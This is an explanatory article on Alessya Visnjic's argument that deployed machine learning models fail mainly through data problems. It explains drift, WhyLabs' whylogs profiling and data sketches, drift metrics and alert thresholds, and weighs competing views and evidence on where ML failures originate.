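# Alessya Visnjic on why AI systems fail in production: data quality, drift and observability

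## Visnjic's argument and the experience behind it

A machine learning model is a program that gets most of its behaviour from data. Engineers train it on past examples, such as sales records or speech recordings, then deploy it by connecting it to a live service, where it makes predictions about new cases. Keeping it working after that is a separate job called MLOps, short for machine learning operations. The term also covers the tools, practices and working culture involved.

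Alessya Visnjic is an engineer who ran machine learning systems at Amazon and then headed WhyLabs, a Seattle company that sold software for watching AI systems in use. She argues that most failures of deployed AI begin in the data, and that the people responsible for the systems often do not notice these failures. She recommends continuously recording a model's inputs and outputs.

### From Amazon to WhyLabs

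Visnjic joined Amazon in 2008, straight from the University of Washington, and first worked on conventional software. In an interview recorded in August 2021 for James Le's podcast Datacast, she described building automated tests that cut the time needed to check new code from days or weeks to hours. She also worked on the speed of the retail site, where some pages took more than a minute to load. Her team timed the components of a page, noticed when one slowed down, and traced the slowdown to a change in code or configuration, which engineers could then fix or undo.

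In 2013 she moved to Berlin to join Amazon's new machine learning centre, where her job was to connect the researchers with the business units. She launched a demand forecasting platform that covered a quarter of Amazon's global retail business, and she took calls at midnight when a forecast came out wrong. Shoppers behave differently during holidays, and she recalled that "a lot of ML applications got derailed" then. From 2015 she helped build an internal platform for Amazon's scientists, who were reluctant to give up their own tools. Easier access to the company's data, the feature they had asked for most, won them over.

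Visnjic left Amazon in 2017, according to the Seattle technology site GeekWire, and later joined the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute created by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. There she judged which research might become a product. She prototyped tools for explaining, testing and monitoring models, and asked practitioners what went wrong with their models. Many of their stories resembled her own. In 2019 she founded WhyLabs with Andy Dang and Sam Gracie, both formerly of Amazon, and Maria Karaivanova, a former executive at the internet company Cloudflare. WhyLabs designed its product to prevent or diagnose what Visnjic called "model meltdowns".

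The business lasted a little over five years. On January 23, 2025, WhyLabs released its platform as open-source software, and it kept the hosted version open to existing customers until March 9. Apple had by then made a deal for the company. AI Fund, an investor, lists WhyLabs as "acquired in 2025", as GeekWire noted when it first reported the deal. The European Commission's notice, quoted in a later GeekWire article, describes a narrower deal in which Apple obtained the right to hire certain employees in the Americas and a non-exclusive licence to WhyLabs' intellectual property. Boyce (2025), in *Apple reports deals with TrueMeeting, WhyLabs to EU regulators*, also described a deal to hire staff. All four founders went to Apple, where Visnjic became an engineering leader.

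### Observability, drift and health

Visnjic uses "observability" to mean that people can tell a system's state and health from its outputs. For AI systems, those outputs include statistics on the data entering a model and the predictions leaving it. Monitoring is the narrower task of using software to compare chosen signals with a baseline, such as last month's values or the training data, and alert an operator when they deviate. The operator still has to find out why the signal changed, which is one reason Visnjic treats monitoring as only part of observability.

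A data quality problem is a fault in the data itself, such as missing values, a changed format, or a weight in pounds where the model expects kilograms. Data drift can occur even when every record is correct. Ubuntu's *ML observability* defines it as a change over time in the distribution of the input data. For example, a shop's customers may be ten years younger on average than those in the training set. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer. For example, a flat may sell for a third more than it did three years ago, though its size and address are the same. A model trained on the old sales will give the old price, and nothing in the flat's data will look unusual.

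Let X stand for the inputs and Y for the correct answers. Data drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, and concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the distribution of the answers given the inputs. A fixed model computes its predictions from X alone, so if P(X) stays the same, so does the distribution of the predictions, however much P(Y|X) changes. An operator who monitors only inputs and predictions therefore cannot detect concept drift that occurs without data drift.

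People in the field use "data drift" and "concept drift" loosely. In a 2021 article on WhyLabs, VentureBeat explained "data drift" as a change in what the model is trying to predict, which is closer to concept drift. WhyLabs (2021) advertised that it monitored the distribution of predictions for concept drift, but this works only when the inputs also change.

WhyLabs divided its alerts into data health and model health, a distinction Visnjic also discussed in *Observability for Machine Learning*, a 2022 episode of The Cloudcast podcast. Data health is whether the data reaching the model is complete, in the right format and similar to the baseline. Model health is how well the predictions serve their purpose, and WhyLabs tracked it through the predictions, performance measures and any related business figures. One can be good while the other is poor. The model that prices flats is failing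 on healthy data, while another model may still predict well for customers ten years younger than the ones it learned from.

Operators need the ground truth, meaning the correct answers, to score a model's predictions, and the wait for it depends on the task. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022) gives a range for recommendation systems. A click on a suggested Reddit forum comes within seconds. For a long article or video, the wait can be minutes or hours, and in extreme cases days or weeks. Other tasks take even longer, such as lending, where it may take months to learn whether a borrower repays.

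### The argument

Visnjic made her case mainly in 2021 and 2022, when most commercial models forecast, ranked or classified things. She revised it for generative AI in 2024. Her argument combines several claims, and a reader can accept some without accepting the rest.

Her starting point is that a model's behaviour can change while its code stays the same. "ML systems can be swayed by changes in the distribution of data," she told Le, and also by bugs in the pipelines that prepare the data. One of her examples is speech recognition that got worse when people began wearing masks. Masks muffle the voice, so the recordings reaching the model no longer resembled the ones it had learned from. Her old method for slow web pages would not have helped, because it traced the problem to a change in code or configuration that an engineer could undo, and here there was no such change.

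The holiday failures at Amazon fit the same pattern. The WhyLabs article, which the blog index Plushcap credits to Visnjic, extends the claim to all models, stating that however robust a model is, "it will decay in performance" as the world around it changes. That goes further than her examples, which show only that a change in the data can damage a model. How fast a given model decays depends on how fast the part of the world it deals with changes, and some parts hardly change.

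Her boldest claim is that "most issues originate in the data that the models consume," as she told VentureBeat in 2021. She called this the "weird thing" about AI failures. The word "consume" suggests data that reaches a model after deployment, but in an interview the same year on the podcast DataFramed, she also blamed poorly collected training data. Including training data makes the claim cover more failures, but her remedy, monitoring, is less suited to catching them. Monitoring compares live data with a baseline, which is often the training data. If that data left out a group of people or had wrong labels, live inputs may still match it closely, in which case the operator will get no alert.

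In a March 2022 WhyLabs post, *How Observability Uncovers the Effects of ML Technical Debt*, Visnjic and her colleague Bernease Herman argued that some of the most frequent failures come from programmed changes to the data and changes in how an organisation uses it, rather than from natural drift. In their hypothetical example, a website that used to ask customers for a nine-digit US zip code is updated to ask new customers for only five digits. The model now receives values it never saw in training. The data pipeline may also start to read the codes as whole numbers instead of text, so that a Boston code such as 02108 loses its leading zero. Predictions get worse for every new customer. Retraining the model might hide the problem for a while, but it would not fix the cause.

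The fault in this example reached the model as data, and a check on the data would have caught it, but it began when somebody changed the code of a web form. An engineer who sorts failures by where they show up would call it a data failure, which would support Visnjic's argument. One who sorts them by what somebody did wrong might call it a software failure. Any figure for the share of failures that "originate in data" depends on which of these rules the counter uses.

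She also holds that such failures are hard to see. A model's predictions are probabilistic, she told Le, and until the ground truth arrives "it is hard to tell whether model predictions are correct or not". If a lender's model puts a borrower's chance of default at 3 percent and the borrower defaults, that default alone does not make the prediction wrong. An error becomes visible only once the outcomes of many loans are known. In the meantime, the system keeps returning answers in the normal format at the normal speed.

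Engineers call this a silent failure. The system keeps running without an error message while its answers get worse. Visnjic and Herman wrote in the WhyLabs post that degradation "can be silent and insidious", and that a shift in the data can cripple a model "without triggering any of the typical DevOps alarms" (DevOps is the usual set of practices for releasing and running software). In his introduction to *AI in Action E349*, a podcast episode with Visnjic as guest, Valentine (2022) said more bluntly that the model "stops working and you don't even know".

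Visnjic thinks that tracking a model's accuracy reveals problems too late. By the time a decline appears in the performance figures, as she put it in the WhyLabs article, "the damage to customer experience has been done". A model makes its prediction as soon as the inputs arrive, but the ground truth comes later, often only after somebody has acted on the prediction and seen the result. A check on the inputs can therefore raise an alarm before accuracy can be measured. This saves a great deal of time for loans, but very little for a recommender that gets its clicks within seconds.

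The zip code case shows that overall accuracy can hide a failure in a small group of customers, even when accuracy is measured without delay. Suppose new customers account for 2 percent of predictions, and accuracy for them falls from 90 to 50 percent. Overall accuracy then falls only from 90 to 89.2 percent, which most teams would attribute to noise. The change in the zip code column is obvious on the first day.

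An early alarm shows that the data has changed, but not whether the predictions have suffered. Visnjic partly addresses this by involving more people. She told Le that because a model takes over decisions specialists used to make, those specialists should know how it is behaving and which groups of users a change affects, and should help judge whether the effect is expected. Her scheme therefore depends on human judgement when an alert comes in.

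Finally, Visnjic argued that existing tools had not solved the problem because they did not capture the data. Software companies had long recorded errors, delays and server load, but "standard logs do not capture the most important aspect of the ML system". Practitioners kept asking her simple questions, such as what the model's inputs looked like yesterday and whether they were very different from the training data. To answer, they had to rebuild the state of the whole system or pull large amounts of raw data and process it again. A log made for this purpose would let them look up the answers, and WhyLabs built an open-source library, whylogs, to write one.

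### What she offers as evidence

Visnjic supports her argument with her years on call at Amazon and her conversations with practitioners elsewhere, which she says reached over 150 data science teams. This experience is good evidence for her claims about how models fail. Someone who has been woken by bad forecasts knows that changing data can spoil a model and that ordinary logs are little help in finding out why.

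Her experience is weaker support for the word "most". She has not published a count of failures by cause, and it would be hard to derive one from her on-call work or her conversations with 150 teams. On-call engineers are paged only about problems that a person or program has detected, so their work is a poor sample of failures that nobody detects. She mentioned the 150 teams to Le while explaining why data scientists found it hard to get new tools through their companies' purchasing departments, and she reported only in general terms what those teams told her about the causes of their failures. The 2021 article that Plushcap credits to her also mentions Tay, a chatbot that went wrong on Twitter in 2016, and a public database of AI incidents, but she drew no proportions from either.

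Visnjic was also selling a remedy for the problem she described. Her statement about "most issues" comes from an email to VentureBeat for an article about a $10 million investment in WhyLabs, which sold a data monitoring product. She had done the on-call work years before there was a product to sell, so she may well have formed the belief before starting the business. Still, WhyLabs benefited when customers looked for the causes of failures in their data, so her claim about how often data is the cause needs independent figures.

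## How continuous monitoring of inputs and outputs works

In WhyLabs' method, a program on the customer's own machines summarises each batch of a model's inputs and predictions as it passes through. The program sends the summaries to a database that stores them in chronological order. Monitoring software then compares each new summary with a baseline, and an operator investigates any alert.

### What a profile holds

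A program called whylogs writes the summaries, which are known as profiles. A profile describes a batch of data one column at a time. A column can be a single input, such as a customer's age, or the model's predictions. WhyLabs' *Inspecting Profiles* demonstrates this on a made-up table of nine animals, in which the fish's number of legs is entered as "fins".

| Column | Rows | Missing | Types of value | Distinct values | Median |
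|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 9 | 0 | 9 text | 7 | none |
| legs | 9 | 3 | 4 whole numbers, 1 decimal, 1 text | 4 | none |
| weight | 9 | 0 | 9 decimals | 9 | 4.3 |

For text columns, whylogs also lists the most frequent values, in this example "jellyfish" with a count of three. For numerical columns, it adds the mean, minimum, maximum and a set of quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the data lies, so the median is the 50 percent quantile.

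Some of these figures are easy to update as records arrive. According to Backus and Herman in *Data Logging*, the figures that whylogs tracks exactly include the row count, missing values, minimum, maximum and mean. Quantiles and distinct counts are harder, because an exact median would require storing much of the data and an exact distinct count would require storing every different value.

The whylogs library uses data sketches, which are small data structures that give approximate answers after one pass over the data. They come from Apache DataSketches, software that Yahoo first wrote to analyse web logs. The KLL quantile sketch is named after Karnin, Lang and Liberty, who described it in *Optimal Quantile Approximation in Streams* (2016). It collects values in a buffer. When the buffer is full, the program sorts the values and discards every second one, and each remaining value then counts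 as two. The program chooses at random which half to keep, so 3, 5, 8 and 12 become either 3 and 8 or 5 and 12. The remaining values move to a higher buffer, where the next round makes each one count as four. Every round shifts the estimated ranks slightly up or down, but the errors tend to cancel out because the choice is random.

WhyLabs used an algorithm called HyperLogLog to estimate the number of distinct values. It turns each value into a random-looking binary number and records the longest run of zeros at the start of any number so far. About one in 1,024 distinct values produces a number that starts with ten zeros, so a long run suggests that there have been many distinct values. Repeated values don't affect the estimate because the same value always produces the same number. The algorithm splits the values into many groups and averages the groups' results to get a steadier estimate.

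According to Apache DataSketches, a quantile sketch at the default setting grows only from about 2.5 kilobytes for a million values to 3 kilobytes for 17 billion. Its rank error is 1.33 percentage points, so its median should lie between the true 48.67th and 51.33rd percentiles.

The same error matters more at the extremes. An estimate of the 99 percent quantile could be anything from the 97.67 percent quantile to the maximum. In data with a few huge values, these can be far apart, and Masson, Rim and Lee warn in *DDSketch* that such large errors often occur in practice. A bigger sketch reduces the error. In its own experiments, WhyLabs used a sketch of about 22 kilobytes, with an error of less than 0.35 percentage points.

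### Why merging matters

A large service runs on many machines, each of which sees only part of the data. An operator may also want to look at periods ranging from a single hour to a whole month. Medians are harder to combine across machines and periods than means, which can be calculated from separate totals and counts.

Suppose a shop's three orders on Monday are worth $1, $2 and $3, and its three on Tuesday are worth $4, $10 and $12. The daily medians are $2 and $10, and the median of all six orders is $3.50. If Monday's orders are instead $1, $2 and $9, and Tuesday's are $8, $10 and $12, the daily medians are the same, but the median of all six is $8.50. So no formula can recover the combined median from the daily medians alone, and the same applies to a week of daily medians. Averaging the two daily medians gives $6, which is wrong in both cases.

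The program can merge quantile sketches because they keep some of the original values. It combines buffers of the same level and thins out any that are now too full. To merge HyperLogLog sketches, it keeps the longer run of zeros in each group. Seven daily profiles therefore become a weekly profile about the size of one daily profile.

WhyLabs promised that sketches merge "without losing statistical accuracy". According to *Optimal quantile estimation* (2024), the most compact version of KLL does not guarantee this for every pair of sketches, and the version that does takes more space. Most operators can spare the extra space when sketches are a few kilobytes.

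### Baselines and alerts

WhyLabs kept the profiles in Apache Druid, a database suited to time series, according to BigDATAwire's *WhyLabs Goes In Search of AI Observability* (2022). The operator could compare them with a reference profile (such as one of the training data), a past period when the data was healthy, or a trailing window (such as the last seven days), according to WhyLabs' *Monitor Manager Overview*.

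If the baseline is the training data, an alert means that the model is getting cases unlike those it learned from. If the baseline is a trailing window, an alert means only that something has changed lately, and slow drift can go unnoticed. For example, if customers' average age falls by a month every week, no week looks unusual next to the one before, but after a year the average customer is more than four years younger.

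The simplest alert uses a fixed limit. WhyLabs also offered a rule that accounted for normal variation by raising an alert when a statistic was too many standard deviations from its baseline average. If 2 percent of a column's values are usually missing, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a limit of three standard deviations triggers an alert above 3.5 percent. For seasonal data, WhyLabs offered a forecasting model trained by default on the last 30 days. That period is long enough to capture weekly patterns, such as busy Saturdays, but too short to include last year's Christmas, so the holiday rushes Visnjic remembered from Amazon could still trigger an alert.

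Andy Dang, who led engineering at WhyLabs, said in SE Radio's *Andy Dang on AI / ML Observability* that most teams check for drift once a day, because they cannot detect a change in distribution from a handful of predictions. But teams want to know immediately if data stops arriving or arrives out of date.

### Two data quality faults

One WhyLabs customer's system became unusable when an outside supplier switched from five-digit to nine-digit ZIP codes, according to BigDATAwire. Dang told SE Radio what is probably the same story, adding that the new codes contained a hyphen and that the model had never processed anything like them.

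The counts of each type show the change only if the column held the old codes as whole numbers, because a code with a hyphen can only be text. The customer's model processed text, and Dang said that monitoring the distribution of the input revealed the fault. In a profile, the most frequent values would all be new and the number of distinct values would jump, since each five-digit area contains many nine-digit codes.

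WhyLabs' monitor for data types compared only the most frequent type in a column, so if a quarter of the values changed from text to whole numbers, the column still counted as text. In Visnjic and Herman's hypothetical case, where the codes changed only for new customers, this monitor would raise no alert until those customers were in the majority. A monitor on the share of each type, which WhyLabs' *Metrics* also lists, could react much sooner.

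Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher whose AI Fund had invested in WhyLabs, gave a hypothetical example in *AI, Privacy, and the Cloud* (2022). A hospital adopts a more precise notation for body temperature and leaves the old temperature field empty, so a model that still reads that field gets no temperature data. Monitoring the share of missing values would reveal this, because the share jumps from near zero to near 100 percent. Monitoring only the median might miss it, because if a few wards kept filling in the old field, their patients' median temperature would look normal.

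### A drift case

Suppose an online shop's model takes the customer's device as an input. In the training data, 50 percent of customers used a phone, 30 percent a laptop and 20 percent a tablet. Today the shares are 30, 30 and 40 percent. Every record is correct, so this is data drift, and the operator needs to measure how large it is.

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) to check that the customers they score still resemble those their credit model learned from. With q for the baseline share of a category and p for its current share, the formula is:

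PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

H = √(½ × Σ (√p − √q)²)

| Device | q | p | (p − q) × ln(p / q) | (√p − √q)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.102 | 0.025 |
| Laptop | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Tablet | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.139 | 0.034 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.241 | 0.060 |

The PSI is therefore about 0.24, and the Hellinger distance is the square root of half of 0.060, or about 0.17.

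A PSI of 0.24 is a significant change under one published rule but falls just short under another. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule with a threshold of 0.2, while *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives one with a threshold of 0.25.

The thresholds for the Hellinger distance are further apart. Evidently AI, which makes a rival monitoring tool, reports drift from 0.1 upwards. WhyLabs' *Drift Algorithm Configuration*, a guide to the whylogs library, classes 0.17 as "possible drift". WhyLabs' paid platform would not have raised an alert at 0.17, because it used the Hellinger distance by default with a threshold of 0.7, according to WhyLabs' *monitor_schema.models.DriftConfig*.

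That default is very tolerant for a column like this one. Even if every customer switched to a laptop, the distance would be 0.67, still below the threshold. But WhyLabs told users that the right value depends on their data, and used 0.4 in its example.

For categories, the whylogs library uses a chi-square test by default. The test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had really changed. The library reports drift when this value is below 0.05. With 100 customers in each batch, the p-value for the shift in devices is about 0.003. But with enough data, a test will also detect differences too small to matter. In WhyLabs' *Understanding Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) Tests for Data Drift on Profiled Data*, once each sample had 5,000 values, a test for numerical columns flagged a shift that the experimenters had considered safe to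 ignore.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a standard error for the PSI, which would let banks control how often chance alone triggers an alarm. Someone still has to decide how large a real change must be to deserve attention. Du Pisanie and colleagues argue that rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically and that p-values are of doubtful use in very large samples.

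### Finding the cause

An alert gives a column and a time, and the operator has to work out what went wrong. In the talk *Large Scale Data & ML Monitoring with whylogs*, Visnjic recommended profiling data across the whole pipeline. The operator can then trace the column back from the model towards its source, looking for the first stage at which its profile changed. WhyLabs also matched alerts about a model's performance with alerts about its inputs.

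The fix depends on the cause. Dang gave the example of a system that starts recording purchases in cents instead of dollars. Every quantile becomes a hundred times larger, and the data engineers have to correct the field or warn the teams that use it. If customers really are spending more, the engineers have nothing to correct, and the machine learning team may need to retrain the model.

An operator often cannot tell which it is from the profile alone. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit, which adds one enquiry to every record. The column drifts and the scores get worse, although nobody has become a riskier borrower. The operator would have to learn about the new lender from another source.

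Monitoring takes more work when a model has many inputs. Dang mentioned models with thousands of them, where drift in 1 percent of 5,000 columns means 50 alerts. He suggested starting with the inputs that most influence the predictions and watching for sudden rises in the number of drifting columns.

### Profiling everything or taking a sample

WhyLabs advised teams against storing only a random sample of their data to save effort. WhyLabs' *Observe* promised "never sampling" because sampling "distorts the distributions" and causes many false alarms.

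In a simple random sample, every record has the same chance of selection, so the shares are right on average and the claim about distortion, taken literally, is wrong. The shares do vary by chance. If half of all customers use a phone, their share in a sample of 1,000 will usually be between 47 and 53 percent. An operator who allows for this variation when setting the threshold can avoid most of the false alarms it would cause.

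WhyLabs had a better case on rare faults. If 1 row in 10,000 is broken, a sample of 1,000 rows has about a 90 percent chance (0.9999^1,000) of containing no broken row. A sample needs about 30,000 rows to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A profile of a million rows covers all 100 or so broken ones, but it helps only if the fault affects a statistic. It would reveal a missing value or an absurd maximum, but not a temperature of 38 degrees recorded as 37.

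Backus and Herman tested the two methods at WhyLabs. They drew 100,000 records from each of several distributions and compared a profile with a sample that took up the same number of bytes. Over 24 runs, the profile was on average more accurate on every statistic they measured, most clearly for data with extreme values. However, comparing the methods at equal size favours the more compact one, and many teams can use a larger sample. Herman (2022), in *Observability at the long tail*, showed a sample of 495,000 rows out of 198 million. If 1 row in 10,000 were broken, that sample would contain about 50 broken rows.

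Profiling everything is also cheap by WhyLabs' figures. *Benchmarks of whylogs* reports that 16 machines profiled 290 million rows with 43 columns in 2.7 minutes, at a cost of 22 cents. A sample, however, keeps whole rows, so an analyst can later ask questions that nobody thought of when the logging began. A team can use profiles to raise alerts and a sample to investigate them.

### Privacy and what the summaries lose

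Ng's hospital could send its profiles to an outside company without sending any patient's record, which helps protect privacy. But a profile can still contain some of the original values, so WhyLabs' *Data Privacy* went too far in claiming that nobody could use a profile to reconstruct the original data. WhyLabs' *Data Privacy and Security* gives the example of a column of email addresses, where the list of frequent values would contain real addresses. A maximum is also some individual's value. Small batches reveal even more, because a quantile sketch at Apache's default setting still holds every value in a batch of 128. Customers could turn off the list of frequent values, scramble sensitive columns before profiling them, or leave them out.

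Researchers disagree about whether sketches that count distinct values protect privacy. *Cardinality Estimators do not Preserve Privacy* (2018) concludes that they are almost as sensitive as raw data, because an attacker can learn a good deal from one about whether it counted a particular person. *Order-Invariant Cardinality Estimators Are Differentially Private* (2022) proves that a large class of them protects individuals if there are enough distinct values and the program first discards some of the data at random. A hospital that needs a privacy guarantee would have to check that its sketches meet those conditions.

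Keeping only summaries also hides some faults. Suppose an error in the hospital's software attaches each patient's temperature to another patient's record. The model then receives the wrong temperature for every patient, but the temperature column still contains the same values, so its count, quantiles and frequent values do not change. The profiles of the other columns do not change either, so comparing these profiles cannot reveal the error.

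To detect such a fault, the operator has to measure how columns vary together. Alongside the PSI, *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) computes the correlations between all numerical columns in the old data and in the new data, then measures the overall size of the difference. This requires whole rows, or statistics collected in advance on pairs of columns. A table with 100 columns has 4,950 pairs.

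## Rival views on what breaks and what to watch

Visnjic's method is one of several that compete within MLOps. MLOps grew out of DevOps, which brought the people who write software and the people who run it into one team. Sculley and colleagues at Google gave it an early theme by warning that machine learning systems build up "technical debt", work that a team puts off now and must do later. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), by Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, noted that a "cottage industry" of start-ups was selling tools for such problems.

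Visnjic and her allies want operators to watch the data first. The makers of NannyML, a rival monitoring tool, would start with prediction quality, because they think much drift is harmless. Some of Google's reliability engineers found that AI systems mostly break in the same ways other large software systems do, so they pay more attention to releases, servers and schedulers.

### The case for each view

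Andrew Ng, who supplied the hospital example, promotes a wider programme called data-centric AI. Developers often leave the dataset unchanged while they improve the model, and Ng wants them to put more of that effort into the data. In a talk quoted in Scale AI's *Doing the data work* (2021), he compared this to a chef spending a lot of time on ingredients before cooking. Some of the 18 machine learning engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed already worked this way. A manager in banking starts with a fixed model because most improvements turn out to come from the data.

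Ng's advice mainly concerns training data, and a team could follow it without monitoring live inputs. Google built a validation program that compares training data with live data. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* gives the example of a model whose inputs include a running count of clicks. If the training pipeline looks up the count later than the live system did, the model learns from values it will never receive in use. The program matches logged live records with the corresponding training records and compares them field by field. It could therefore catch swapped values that leave a column's profile unchanged, as long as only one copy is wrong.

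NannyML's makers think a change in the inputs matters only if it makes the predictions worse. NannyML (2023) recommends that the software alert the team only when measured or estimated performance falls, and that the team then look at drift to find out why.

The argument for blaming ordinary software is that the model is only a small part of an AI system. The rest is storage, schedulers, servers and programs that move data between them. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, listed what usually goes wrong at Google: releases that nobody tested properly, overloaded machines, and systems that interact in unexpected ways. She recommended testing every change before release and making it easy to undo, but also checking the input data for anomalies, so her disagreement with Visnjic is mostly about priorities. *Forecasting Extreme Production Outages in Agile, Big Data and Machine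 Learning Services* (2025) also treats AI outages as a software problem and applies statistical models of software reliability to them.

### Do most failures start in the data?

The best-known count of failures comes from Google. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) used almost 15 years of experience to examine outages in one of the company's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. It classified each outage as ML or non-ML, and separately as distributed or non-distributed. A distributed system runs on many machines that have to coordinate. Most outages were not specific to machine learning.

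Huyen (2022), in *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, reports that 60 of 96 outages were non-ML, which leaves 36 ML outages, or 37.5 percent. McGlohon reports that 30 percent were "inherent to ML" and 40 percent "inherent to distributed systems". The lower ML figure may come from a stricter definition of an ML failure.

Huyen counts 36 ML outages and 60 others. Even if all 36 began in the data, Visnjic would need 13 of the other 60 to have done so to make a majority. That is possible, because Huyen's examples of non-ML causes include a pipeline that joins data from several sources incorrectly, but Huyen does not say how many of the 60 were of this kind.

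Like Visnjic's on-call work, the count covers only failures that somebody noticed. Underwood (2021) said in *ML Outage Fable* that model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents first come to light in public. If data failures are more likely than others to go unnoticed, the count understates their share. The study also covers only one pipeline, at a company with unusually complex infrastructure. Huyen expected the share of ordinary software failures to fall as tools improved, so the figure may not describe systems running in 2026.

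Deciding what counts as a data failure is a bigger difficulty, as the zip code case showed. Here are five possible failures, with their causes divided into data faults, pipeline bugs and changes in the world.

| Failure | Cause | Are the live inputs wrong or unusual? |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduler skips a training run | Pipeline bug | No |
| A program joins two tables incorrectly | Pipeline bug | Yes |
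| A nurse types a weight in pounds instead of kilograms | Data fault | Yes |
| Wind moves a traffic camera | Change in the world | Yes |
| Flats with the same features become dearer | Change in the world | No |

Three of the five failures are data failures if the term covers every failure with wrong or unusual inputs, but only one is if it covers only faults that began in the data. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, listed a similar distinction among the challenges for Google's engineers, who struggled to tell quality problems caused by infrastructure from those caused by the model or the data.

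Monitoring the data can be useful under either rule, because it can reveal a bug in the code. Huyen reports that the technology chief of a monitoring company attributed 80 percent of detected drifts to human error. That is one seller's estimate, but Huyen also thinks a large share of apparent drift comes from internal errors, such as pipeline bugs, wrongly filled missing values and the wrong version of a model. If Huyen is right, Visnjic's remedy is better supported than her claim about causes.

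In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) report that 92 percent of the practitioners they interviewed had experienced a "data cascade", a data problem whose harmful effects build up over time. This finding is often useful to the data-first side. Between May and July 2020, the researchers interviewed 53 people who worked on AI for high-stakes uses such as health care, farming and road safety. Twenty-three were in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 were in the US, and 14 were in East and West African countries.

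The 92 percent is a share of people, so it does not show that 92 percent of failures came from data. Someone who had one data cascade and ten bad software releases would count the same as someone who had only the cascade. The interviewers also asked mainly about data and had no matching figure for other kinds of failure. Their study is good evidence that serious data problems are common in this kind of work, but it does not show how they rank against software faults.

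Changes in the physical world affected 54.7 percent of the people interviewed for the paper. In one Indian road safety project, the slightest movement of a camera could stop the system from detecting traffic violations. Cascades of this kind took up to two or three years to appear, nearly always after deployment, and monitoring the live images might have revealed them sooner.

Many of those interviewed had experienced more than one kind of cascade, and 43.4 percent had run into trouble because developers knew too little about the subject. One team in India predicted where poachers would strike, but patrollers told them the locations were wrong. Most past attacks were missing from the training data. Monitoring live inputs would not have revealed this gap, and the team needed to talk to the patrollers earlier.

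Shankar and colleagues asked their 18 engineers about a wider range of work, including chatbots, advertising and self-driving cars. They ranked the engineers' data problems by frequency, with late ground truth first, followed by missing or corrupted data, and slow, natural drift last. One engineer at a website-builder company could not think of a good example of such drift, and one in cybersecurity said that daily retraining kept it from becoming a problem.

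The ranking covers only data problems, so it doesn't show what share of all failures they cause. It supports Visnjic and Herman's view that programmed changes to the data cause more trouble than natural drift. It fits less well with the warning in the WhyLabs article that every model decays as the world changes, at least for teams that can retrain easily.

Retraining has limits. A team needs recent ground truth to retrain on, and a corrupted column will corrupt the new model too. Retraining also doesn't update every part of a system. One engineer described an input that sorted numbers into ranges and became useless as the numbers changed.

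AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises against retraining on a fixed schedule without considering drift. Yet none of the engineers in the interviews had a scientific way to choose a schedule, and one started each retraining run when the previous one finished, every three to four hours. That seems reasonable for a recommender system, but a lender gets its ground truth too late to do the same.

### Do drift alerts predict harm?

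Suppose a team tests 500 inputs for drift once a day, and each test has a 1 percent chance of a false alert. The team will get an average of 5 false alerts a day (500 × 0.01), or about 1,800 a year, even if nothing changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of a day without a false alert is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. If a harmful fault occurs once every 50 days and always triggers one alert, the team will see 250 false alerts for every real one.

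Using a stricter threshold to lower each test's false-positive rate to 0.002 percent would leave about one false alert every 100 days, though the tests would miss some smaller shifts. But this removes only the alerts that arise by chance. If an input has changed in a way that does not affect the predictions, a better test will just detect the change more reliably.

NannyML demonstrated this in 2023 with records of electricity use in the Moroccan city of Tetouan. The company trained a model on data from January to mid-October 2017, tested it on data up to the end of November, and treated December as live use. December was colder, and the software reported drift in temperature and humidity, the model's two most influential inputs, but the model's average error stayed within its normal limits.

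This result raises a doubt about Andy Dang's advice to start with the most influential inputs, because those inputs gave the needless alerts. But the test was easy for the model, because its training data included winter weather from January and February and the live period lasted only a month. *Developing AI Products Part 5* gives a harder case, in which a model of electricity demand has to handle weather unlike any in its training data.

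Drift can also improve a model's performance. NannyML's *There's Data Drift, But Does It Matter?* points out that new cases may be easier than the old ones. A lender's model will probably make fewer mistakes if more applicants have either excellent or terrible credit records, and more mistakes if many are borderline. A drift measure shows how much the data has changed, but not whether the cases have become easier or harder.

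The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed complained most about false alerts. One who worked on recommender systems ignored most alerts and estimated that 90 percent needed no immediate action. Another, in finance, used drift records mainly to explain a fall in performance after it happened and doubted that the records could prevent one. False alerts can also make predictions less accurate if the system responds by rejecting the data and switching to a simpler backup model.

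These complaints are about alerts, and the same interviews contain support for observability in the wider sense. When the researchers asked an engineering manager in self-driving cars how to tell that a model was underperforming, the closest thing to an answer was a high degree of observability in every part of the pipeline. The first edition of the study named velocity, validation and versioning as the keys to success. The later edition, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024), replaced validation with visibility.

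### When the inputs do not change

False alerts waste time, but getting no alert may be worse for a lender. Suppose its model gives each of 1,000 applicants a 3 percent chance of default, so the lender expects about 30 defaults. Then the economy worsens. The next 1,000 applicants have the same incomes, debts and credit records as the first group, but about 60 of them default.

This is concept drift without data drift, so the scores do not move and every drift measure stays near zero. The lender needs repayment data to detect the problem, but with that data it is easy to see. If 30 defaults are expected, chance alone would rarely produce more than about 45.

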